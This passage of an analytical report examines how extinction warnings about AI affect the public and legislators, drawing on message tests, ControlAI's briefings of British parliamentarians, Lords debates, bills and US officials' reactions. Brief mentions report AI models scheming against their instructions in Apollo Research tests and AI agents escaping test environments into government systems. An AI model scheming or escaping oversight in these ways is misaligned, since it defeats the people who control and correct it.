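| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most and also gained the most confidence in their answers, though an hour with one side's best speaker is weak grounds for confidence. The 20% of experts who moved the other way were only two people, too few to support a general conclusion. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing might find human values easier to understand.

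The respondents had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Forty others filled in the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because the talk didn't impress them. There was no comparison group, so the change could partly reflect politeness towards the speaker or the effect of answering the same question twice. Soares had an obvious stake in the outcome. Above all, the survey included no request to act, so it cannot show whether the people who raised their estimates went on to write to Congress.

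An earlier study, in 2023, reached a less committed audience. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people news articles and videos about extinction, including a CNN video about the physicist Stephen Hawking's fears and a short explanation from the news site Vox. According to *Paper Summary*, which describes Alexia Georgiadis's research for the group, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos were more effective than articles.

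Georgiadis also reported that awareness increased among 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item they saw. She counted everyone who ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction afterwards or mentioned it for the first time, and she grouped people who ranked it lower with those who did not change. This can overstate the effect. If an article had no effect, but 20% of readers happened to move AI up their list and another 20% happened to move it down, she would still count awareness as having increased among 20% of readers. The rise in the average estimate does not have this flaw, since decreases pull an average down, but she again had no comparison group and questioned participants immediately afterwards.

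Better evidence comes from the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi described earlier, which did have a control group. They found that headlines about extinction made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing it. *Effective AI Outreach*, a small pilot study, likewise concluded that brief educational material can raise concern about catastrophic AI risks. It is reasonably safe to conclude that extinction messages can change what people believe, at least for the duration of a survey.

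### Stories with a victim

Writers may be able to make remote dangers more persuasive by describing a single victim. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half the stories followed an individual victim, and half used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern about AI, but those with a victim raised it more, and participants found them more vivid.

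The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only one set in the future, while the others drew on real news reports. People can evidently care about something that hasn't happened yet if they can imagine it happening to someone. Extinction warnings usually give a number of deaths too large to bring any particular person to mind.

None of these stories described extinction, and the researchers measured concern, not action. Their result also seems slightly at odds with the failure of the Seismic message about the AI therapist, which was written in the first person and meant to tell a story. That message was one sentence, which may be too short to make readers care about the narrator. It is also possible that people who chose it as the least compelling message found it worrying, but less so than the prospect of losing their job.

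### Why the rankings differ

The American and British tests had similar results on extinction but seem to conflict on jobs, which came top in the American Seismic test and well below the environment in the British trial. Part of the reason is that they tested different messages. The Seismic test had no environmental theme, and the British trial does not seem to have treated harm to children as a separate argument. If the Seismic test had included a message about water shortages, jobs might have come second even if respondents cared just as much about their work.

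The tasks were different too. People in the American test compared single sentences, and a sentence about unemployment is compelling to people who depend on their wages. British participants spent time reading an argument and then decided whether to act on it. By that point, the attitude that came up in the Seismic focus groups, that workers should look after their own careers, may have mattered more. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Many respondents were pessimistic about AI's effect on employment, yet the researchers began from the observation that AI had not become a strongly divisive political issue. They recorded signatures on Change.org petitions as well as opinions, which is good practice because people don't always act on their opinions.

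The Harvard audience was probably so receptive partly because Soares had about an hour to make his case and answer objections. An extinction message in the Seismic test was only one sentence long and competed with three other messages. A long argument might do better than a slogan even with an ordinary audience, but few campaigners will get an hour of the public's time, and people who choose to come are usually interested already.

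| Test | Participants | What researchers compared | What they measured | Result for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Messages on six themes | Which message people preferred | Lowest theme |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | 11 arguments | Willingness to act, including a real petition | Lowest argument |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | The same people before and after | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
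| Georgiadis | 500 Americans and Dutch people | The same people before and after | Estimated chance of extinction | Rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | About 10,800 Americans and Britons | Groups reading different headlines, or none | Beliefs about what AI can do | Rose slightly |

The first two rows compare extinction with other messages, which is useful for choosing a single message for a leaflet. The rest compare it with saying nothing, which is useful for deciding whether to mention extinction at all. Of the first two, the British trial deserves more weight because its participants had a real petition in front of them. Even there, signing took only a few seconds at the end of a survey, far less effort than attending a council meeting.

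Averages can also hide how the people a campaign most needs respond to a message. In their earlier five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they called "World Guardians", who vote, sign petitions and follow the news more than most people. They worry more about threats to society than about their own jobs, and 57% were concerned about AI making decisions in war. Nobody tested the 18 messages on this group separately. A campaign that needs a thousand committed volunteers might do better with a message this group loves than with one that everybody finds fairly compelling.

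### Petition signers and officials

The respondents in these tests are a poor match for government officials. Americans in the Seismic survey had to choose among messages that were all about AI, while a minister has to weigh AI against other problems, such as hospital waiting lists. A message that beats 17 others about AI may still fail to persuade her that AI should come first. If an adviser does persuade her, she will need to tell the finance ministry what she wants to buy, and neither ranking shows which message would help her do that.

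The tests also end too early to measure how a message affects an adviser's credibility over time. A frightening message about jobs could do best in an October survey, then discredit the adviser by the following summer if employment held up. An extinction warning with no date is less likely to be contradicted by events, though it might make an official doubt the adviser's judgement immediately.

The rankings are more useful for predicting pressure from voters. A Seattle councillor who receives thousands of emails about a data centre can see that her constituents find the argument compelling, even if she doesn't. If a campaign aims to influence legislators in this way, the British trial is a reason to talk about electricity and water, at least if the campaigners would be content with rules about those issues, since a moratorium on new data centres doesn't require anyone to test an AI model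 for dangerous capabilities.

In a private meeting, a message that convinces a few legislators to act may achieve more than one that mildly interests many. Suppose that one message mildly interests 60 legislators out of 100, and another convinces five that they must act but doesn't interest the other 95. The first would be more popular, but the second might produce a bill, because only one legislator is needed to introduce it. The bill would still need votes from many of the other 95 to pass.

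## How do legislators respond when told that AI could cause extinction?

In Britain, legislators have responded more favourably than their own staff predicted. When the campaign group ControlAI briefed parliamentarians on extinction risk, about half of those who did not already support the campaign signed a statement that mentions the risk. Some later spoke in debates, and one introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government declined to back it. In Washington, congressional staff who heard a proposal to ban or pause superintelligence research tended to end the meeting. The difference may have more to do with what each group was asked to support than with how the danger was described. This is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from campaigners, and the one large experiment on legislators did not cover extinction.

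### An experiment on 7,300 state legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who run a laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They sent each legislator one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

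Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group, and expert information worked about as well. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, 6.5% of those who received a story would have. Messages about social and ethical effects did as well as messages about economics and geopolitics, among both Democrats and Republicans. Legislators engaged much more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, as did those from states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

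None of the six messages was about extinction, so the experiment can't show whether that subject would have attracted more clicks or fewer. It does show that legislators will look at a message about AI that has nothing to do with jobs or China, and that a story can compete with a fact sheet for their attention. But clicks measure only attention, and aides may have made some of them. Schiff and Schiff also sent their emails a year before ChatGPT appeared, when most recipients had little reason to have an opinion about AI.

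A survey of local elected officials gives some idea of what politicians worry about before campaigners reach them. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) questioned 524 officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. For 2025 to 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, 64% expected weaker data security and 53% expected a threat to American democracy. The headline results do not include extinction.

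These officials became more pessimistic about AI over the year. The share who expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The 2023 statement may have contributed a little, since the second round took place in the weeks around it, but ChatGPT had been in the news for six months by then. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Most of these officials already support regulation, so a campaigner probably doesn't need to mention extinction to persuade people like them.

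### What British parliamentarians signed

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It started approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts among them, offering each a briefing and then asking them to sign a short statement. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say that specialised AI benefits growth, innovation and public services, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to deliver the binding rules it has promised for the most powerful systems.

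ControlAI first showed its statement to a number of MPs and parliamentary staff. They said that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it," according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez, who gave the briefings, admits that she sometimes believed them, but ControlAI kept the word.

| By | Briefings | Signatures |
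|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians | 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | Over 100 in total |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 in total; about 48.5% of those briefed who were not already supporters |

The early figure comes from *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), and the latest ones come from lgonza, who co-wrote a favourable assessment of the campaign. The 125 legislators included 93 members of the two Houses of Parliament, split almost equally between them, and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

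The staff were wrong that nobody would sign. The supporters listed on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, so the list is not confined to obscure politicians or people new to the subject.

The rise from a third to about a half is harder to attribute to the word "extinction", because the statement hadn't changed. By then, García Martínez had more practice and could show each new person a longer list of colleagues who had signed. She recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to others, and meetings became easier to arrange.

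Colleagues may have mattered more than the briefings for some signatories. If all 160 meetings had been first briefings of one person each, a success rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, and the remaining 47 or so would have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents account for only five to ten signatures. This rough arithmetic suggests that many parliamentarians signed without hearing the full argument about extinction from ControlAI.

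### Showing the names instead of making the claim

García Martínez says that if she tells a parliamentarian that AI poses an extinction risk, he is likely to ask "How so?", and she has to prove it. As a policy adviser at a campaign group, she thinks she lacks the authority to do that convincingly. So she quotes the 2023 statement instead, hands over the list of signatories and briefly explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. She describes parliamentarians scanning the page and sometimes remarking, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates."

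When García Martínez cites the eminent people who signed the extinction warning, a parliamentarian has to judge whether they could all be foolish or dishonest, rather than whether García Martínez is credible. With a stranger in the room, that is an uncomfortable conclusion to reach. Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen relied on the same signatories in 2023. Some parliamentarians object that company heads exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but answers that independent scientists have given the same warning and that some employees risked large sums of money to speak out.

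Nobody has tested her two approaches against each other, and she compares them from experience. She writes that parliamentarians are "typically polite and non-confrontational" and won't tell a visitor that her argument is stupid, so she counts signatures and introductions instead of compliments.

García Martínez begins a briefing with the names, then explains that engineers don't write an AI system's abilities line by line. She shows research by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, in which models schemed against their instructions. She also brings newspaper articles and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to design, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. A parliamentarian who signs after such a briefing may have found the experiment or the poll more persuasive than the prospect of extinction.

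Legislators and their staff mostly doubted that AI could become powerful or assumed that somebody else would stop it. One staff member said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would halt any project that was too dangerous. Others were defeatist and pointed out that governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Another interrupted García Martínez halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, she began to mention practical steps much earlier, because an extinction warning alone gives legislators nothing to do.

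### What happened in the House of Lords

The campaign soon reached the floor of Parliament. On 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" and to prevent its development in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked what the government was doing to bring about an international moratorium. Ten peers spoke before the minister replied, and the transcript is about the best public record of how legislators respond to this argument (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

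| Peer | On the danger | On a moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt (Labour) | "Huge risks" | For |
| Neville-Jones (Conservative) | A possible catastrophe for humanity | Desirable, but impossible for now |
| Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) | Quoted a 5–20% chance of existential catastrophe | For |
| Tarassenko (crossbench) | Real risks, though experts disagree on timing | Unenforceable |
| Bishop of Hereford | Feared machines with intelligence but no wisdom | For |
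| Stevenson (Labour) | Existing regulators would struggle | Against suppressing development |
| Foster (non-affiliated) | An extinction risk and a national security priority | For |
| Patel (crossbench) | Shared the fear of uncontrollable weapons | Will not work |
| Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | No known way to control such systems | For a ban until experts agree it is safe |
| Markham (Conservative) | Called a risk of about 10% "pretty significant" | Against a one-sided halt |

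None of the ten legislators dismissed the danger as fantasy, but only half supported a moratorium. Most of the others thought a moratorium could not be enforced. Neville-Jones said that the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. Markham accepted that superintelligence might be dangerous, so he worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first while Britain held back. A more frightening account of extinction would probably have made him more anxious for Britain to get there first. He preferred heavy spending on testing models and on ways to switch them off.

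Peers choose which debates to attend, so these ten peers are not a fair sample of the House of Lords. At least two of them thanked ControlAI for its help. Even among people inclined to care about superintelligence, those who believed in the danger did not all agree on what to do about it.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said that AI must remain "secure and controllable". She described the work of the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and said that existing regulators would continue to oversee most uses of AI. She did not mention extinction or say whether the government would seek a moratorium, and she declined to speculate about legislation. She closed by describing AI as a source of national renewal. Three days earlier, in an answer published in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government had said that the definition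 of superintelligence, and whether anyone could achieve it, were matters of "ongoing debate".

### From an amendment to a bill

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents it as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence, based on whether a system can compromise national security and escape human oversight.

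The bill was still before Parliament on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office summarised it as tougher security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, with a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The summary did not mention a power to shut down AI models, so the government had probably not accepted Sobel's proposal.

Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligence a criminal offence, possibly punishable by prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and need the government's support.

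Extinction became less prominent as the campaign moved from a statement to a bill, which covers AI that could seriously damage British security by making the authorities unable to do their jobs. In the Commons, Sobel spoke of a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told colleagues that the country had to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He mentioned extinction in an article for PoliticsHome, but attributed the warning to Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads, much as García Martínez does in her briefings. This doesn't prove that MPs prefer to hear about security, because a criminal law needs a definition that a court can apply, and "might end humanity" would be very difficult to apply.

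Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They called superintelligence a "national and international security threat" and asked Burnham to pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were still "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

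### Ministers who accept the danger and refuse the ban

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He later opposed a new law, for reasons that had little to do with whether the danger was real. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said at the Labour Party's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and copyright law made it illegal to train one.

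A lawyer whom Breese consulted thought Narayan was overstating the law. Owners of books or pictures can sue a company that trains an AI system on them without a licence, but a company that pays for its material breaks no rule by building superintelligence. Narayan's argument is therefore a weak description of British law. Still, if the minister had thought extinction warnings ridiculous, he could have said so. By December 2026 he was suggesting that he was worried about extinction himself.

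Burnham came closer to what the 70 parliamentarians wanted, though nothing he announced amounts to a ban. On 30 November he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He proposed that humans always keep control of AI, that developers be open about risks, and that independent experts check their work. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

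ControlAI's supporters may have influenced Burnham, since they had asked him to use the G20 in September. But he attributed his concern to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with the heads of AI laboratories, and he was speaking soon after the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Campaigners probably made it easier for him to raise the subject, though they are much less likely to have been his main reason for doing so.

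### What the signatures can prove

The strongest reason for caution about ControlAI's success rate is that parliamentarians chose whether to meet its staff. García Martínez at first looked for people with an interest in AI, though she later wrote to many others. By February 2026, about 42% of her 140 first briefings had been with MPs or their offices, or roughly 59 briefings in a house of 650 MPs. Half of those briefed signed, but they had all agreed to spend up to 45 minutes on the subject, and the other 590 or so MPs might have been less receptive.

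ControlAI also used only one statement, so its 48.5% success rate doesn't show whether the word "extinction" raised or lowered support. To measure that, ControlAI would have had to offer some parliamentarians a version without the word. Perhaps 70% would have signed a text about national security alone, or perhaps only 30%, because a milder text would have seemed less urgent.

Parliamentarians could sign the text for several reasons. They could agree that eminent people had warned of extinction, which is true, without sharing that fear. They could also sign because they liked the praise for medical AI or worried about national security. ControlAI's supporters therefore claim slightly more than the signatories agreed to when they call the text a recognition of extinction risk. Some signatories went further, and lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that resulted from the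 briefings.

lgonza considered the request to sign a demanding one, because the subject was new and the regulation somewhat controversial. García Martínez also found that the earliest supporters thought they were taking a risk. Yet the government had promised binding rules in July 2024, as Lord Clement-Jones reminded the House of Lords, and had produced neither a consultation nor a draft. Labour MPs who signed were asking their own side to keep its promise, and Conservatives could criticise it for not having done so. Neither group had to find any money or defend the details of a law. Supporting Sobel's bill was a more serious commitment, so the letter from more than 70 parliamentarians is better evidence of conviction than the original 125 signatures.

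Other events were pushing legislators in the same direction. García Martínez mentions sexual deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI. The committee's MPs cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered government systems. They might have reached the same view without being briefed on extinction.

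### A comparison with eight other campaigns

The most favourable account of ControlAI's work is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, in which lgonza and a co-author compare it with eight other British campaigns and recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The two disclose all of this and invite criticism.

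By one calculation, ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff working on briefings. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 in a year with help from well-connected insiders and an early signature from Boris Johnson. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 a year. On these numbers, ControlAI seems to have recruited remarkably fast for an organisation that started without contacts.

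ControlAI's lead disappears when only MPs are counted. The People's Pledge total includes only MPs, while ControlAI's 125 includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or about 35 a year, which is well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is about the same rate as ControlAI. ControlAI still did well with a subject that most MPs had barely heard of, and Zero Hour may have recruited faster than its average at the beginning.

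Whatever the right rate is, the comparison shows at most that patient, face-to-face briefing works even when it includes warnings of extinction. It can't show that extinction is an effective message, because the other campaigns were about climate change, Europe, Palestine and international development, and differed from ControlAI's in almost every respect.

ControlAI's campaign also provides little evidence about how ministers respond. It concentrated on backbenchers, who can sign statements freely because they don't have to carry them out. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

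### Did the risk or the request cause the "blank stares"?

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, lobbied the US Congress. When its staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional aides, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". The group saw nothing it could do to bring about a global moratorium.

Asked what might change this, it guessed that a ban by the United States alone would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. Less might be enough if Britain, the European Union and China would credibly join, because a major objection was that rivals would pull ahead. These objections are to the policy rather than to the claim that AI is dangerous, since an aide who thought the danger imaginary would be unlikely to support a ban just because China had agreed to stop too. Lord Markham raised much the same objection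 to a moratorium after accepting that the risk was significant.

The group was speculating, however, and said it had not studied attitudes to a moratorium. The aides may also have heard about the ban and the danger at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their reactions to each. Some may not have understood what they were told. García Martínez quotes a Washington advocate who met a member of Congress unaware that people can't readily interpret the workings of a large language model, and a district office director who needed data centres explained. Someone who knows this little about AI will probably look blank at any proposal about superintelligence.

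The Washington and London accounts also differ in who was briefed. The Center for AI Policy was describing meetings with staff, while 126 of García Martínez's 140 briefings were with parliamentarians in person. British staff had been confident that no parliamentarian would sign, and they were wrong. American aides might also be more cautious than the legislators they work for, but an adviser in Washington usually has to get past the aide first.

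ControlAI's work in Canada is a useful check because there it asks for a prohibition. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls for protection from superintelligence to be a national security priority and for an international agreement, with inspections, to prohibit anyone from developing it. Several MPs and senators have signed, including one on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. One staff member met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months. Andrea (2026), who testified for ControlAI, reports that this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings. At one hearing, a speaker said that the world recovers from a nuclear meltdown but "may not get a second chance" with AI smarter than humans (House of Commons of Canada, 2026).

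Legislators do not always stop discussing the issue when they are asked for a ban. But the Canadian request may be easier to accept than a ban in the United States, where the leading companies would bear most of the cost. Canadian legislators can support an international agreement without closing a major domestic industry. Several of the witnesses also came from ControlAI and allied organisations, so the hearings are better evidence that these groups have access to legislators than that legislators agree with them.

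In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by spring 2026, with little more than one full-time employee. Those figures count only meetings, which the Center for AI Policy also had. Since then, some legislators have proposed bans themselves. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, expected the bill to make little progress against the Trump administration and a Republican Congress. A narrower AI Kill Switch Act had attracted sponsors from both parties by July, according to Fortune (2026).

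| Who heard the argument | What the campaigners wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| British parliamentarians briefed by ControlAI | Binding rules that the government had already promised | About half signed |
| Ten peers in the January 2026 debate | An international moratorium | Five in favour |
| British government | A ban on superintelligence | Declined, but sought an international agreement on safety |
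| Canadian MPs and senators | An international prohibition | Some signed; Parliament held hearings |
| US congressional aides | A ban or pause on research | "Blank stares" |

In these cases, support generally weakens as the request requires more of the people who would have to grant it, while the description of the danger changes much less. This suggests that the request explains the blank stares better than the description does, though the cases also differ in country, date and audience.

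An experiment like Schiff and Schiff's could separate the effect of the risk described from the effect of the policy requested. Researchers could email the 7,300 state legislators again, randomly varying whether the message describes extinction or an attack on the power grid, and whether it requests compulsory testing or a ban. Each description would go to about 3,650 people. If around 5% of them clicked, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. They would also need to call the same offices a few months later and ask for a meeting, because a legislator may click on an extinction warning out of curiosity but not want further contact with the sender.

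## Has talk of extinction cost AI safety experts credibility with officials?

Talk of extinction has cost some experts credibility with some officials. In September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, the senior Democrat on a congressional committee said of him, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker, quoted anonymously in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), added that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The same warning led dozens of other members of Congress to call for urgent action.

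There is weaker evidence for the broader complaint that years of extinction talk turned governments against the whole field of AI safety in 2025. Officials who turned away from it that year mostly cited economic growth, competition and distrust of large companies, and the Americans among them were as dismissive of fears about jobs as of warnings about extinction.

### Four ways to lose an official's trust

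Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in 2023 called the focus on cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction" that bordered on "fearmongering". Karine Jean-Pierre may have laughed at the prediction that everyone would die because it sounded like science fiction to her too. But science fiction films can also give officials a way to talk about the danger. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised what he called "The Terminator risk" in September 2026, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). He meant it seriously, and described AI systems that might come to resemble an independent species and "no longer work for us".

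Officials also struggle with claims that nobody can check while they are in office. Members of the US House of Representatives serve two-year terms, so a ten-year forecast spans five terms. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, dismissed the September warnings by saying that "we've all seen this movie before" and that an election was 49 days away.

When officials cannot check a claim about extinction, they may check a related claim instead. In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that doomers had expected one AI system to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but the leading companies' systems had stayed close together. This was a reasonable test of one theory about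 how a catastrophe might begin, but not of whether AI could cause one. Sacks also wrote that the situation could change.

American officials complain most often about the motives behind the warnings. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) that the warnings looked like "rent-seeking" by giant companies that wanted regulation to keep out new competitors. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell. In October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Dario Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" before Anthropic's share sale, and called his comments "panic-inducing", as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

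President Trump thought the company heads were bad at business, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Cruz and Trump could both be right, about different rules. A licence that only rich companies can afford would protect the leading companies, while a long halt would cost them more than anyone. A company head who calls for regulation risks looking greedy to Cruz and foolish to Trump.

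Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he resigned, so he had less to gain than a chief executive. This should have protected him from Cruz's objection, but it did not win over the anonymous Democrat, who objected to the prediction itself.

A warning can also seem out of proportion to what the speaker does or asks for. Senator Rick Scott of Florida told Raw Story that people with families "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family". His complaint applies much more to the companies and their staff than to academics who don't build AI. The best example of a modest request comes from Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who thinks the dangers of AI have arrived. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), he described his own bill, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI, as "pretty modest".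 None of these officials rejected a warning because the proposed remedy was too weak. Asking for more can also backfire, as the Center for AI Policy found when it raised a ban with congressional aides.

### The 2023 dispute over donor-funded staff

Experts outside the companies faced questions about money too. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that takes extinction risks seriously. The three senators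 leading on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biological threats.

The critics whom Bordelon quoted had several different objections:

- Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.
- She also feared that experts with Open Philanthropy's money would promote licences for advanced AI, which would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.
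- Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows should not draft laws or teach lawmakers about subjects in which their backers had an interest.
- David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Only the first of these is about extinction framing. Stretton and Skaggs could have made the same complaints about fellows working on farm subsidies.

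Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not select applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that no particular worldview was expected. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Bordelon wrote that many experts disputed this.

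RAND's role probably looked worse than Horizon's. In April 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was unfinished, but that explanation was unlikely to reassure critics who already suspected a hidden campaign.

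Yet officials seem to have kept trusting these people. Alstott testified to a Senate panel that September about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Several offices defended their fellows to Bordelon, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired one full-time. The critics were researchers, watchdogs and a former congressman, so the article is poor evidence that officials had stopped listening to the network.

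The fellows' connections continued to draw criticism on subjects other than extinction. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later examined Horizon's links to effective altruism in connection with limits on exporting advanced chips to China. National security hawks also tend to favour those limits, so a fellow could have argued for them without warning of extinction.

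### The turn of 2025

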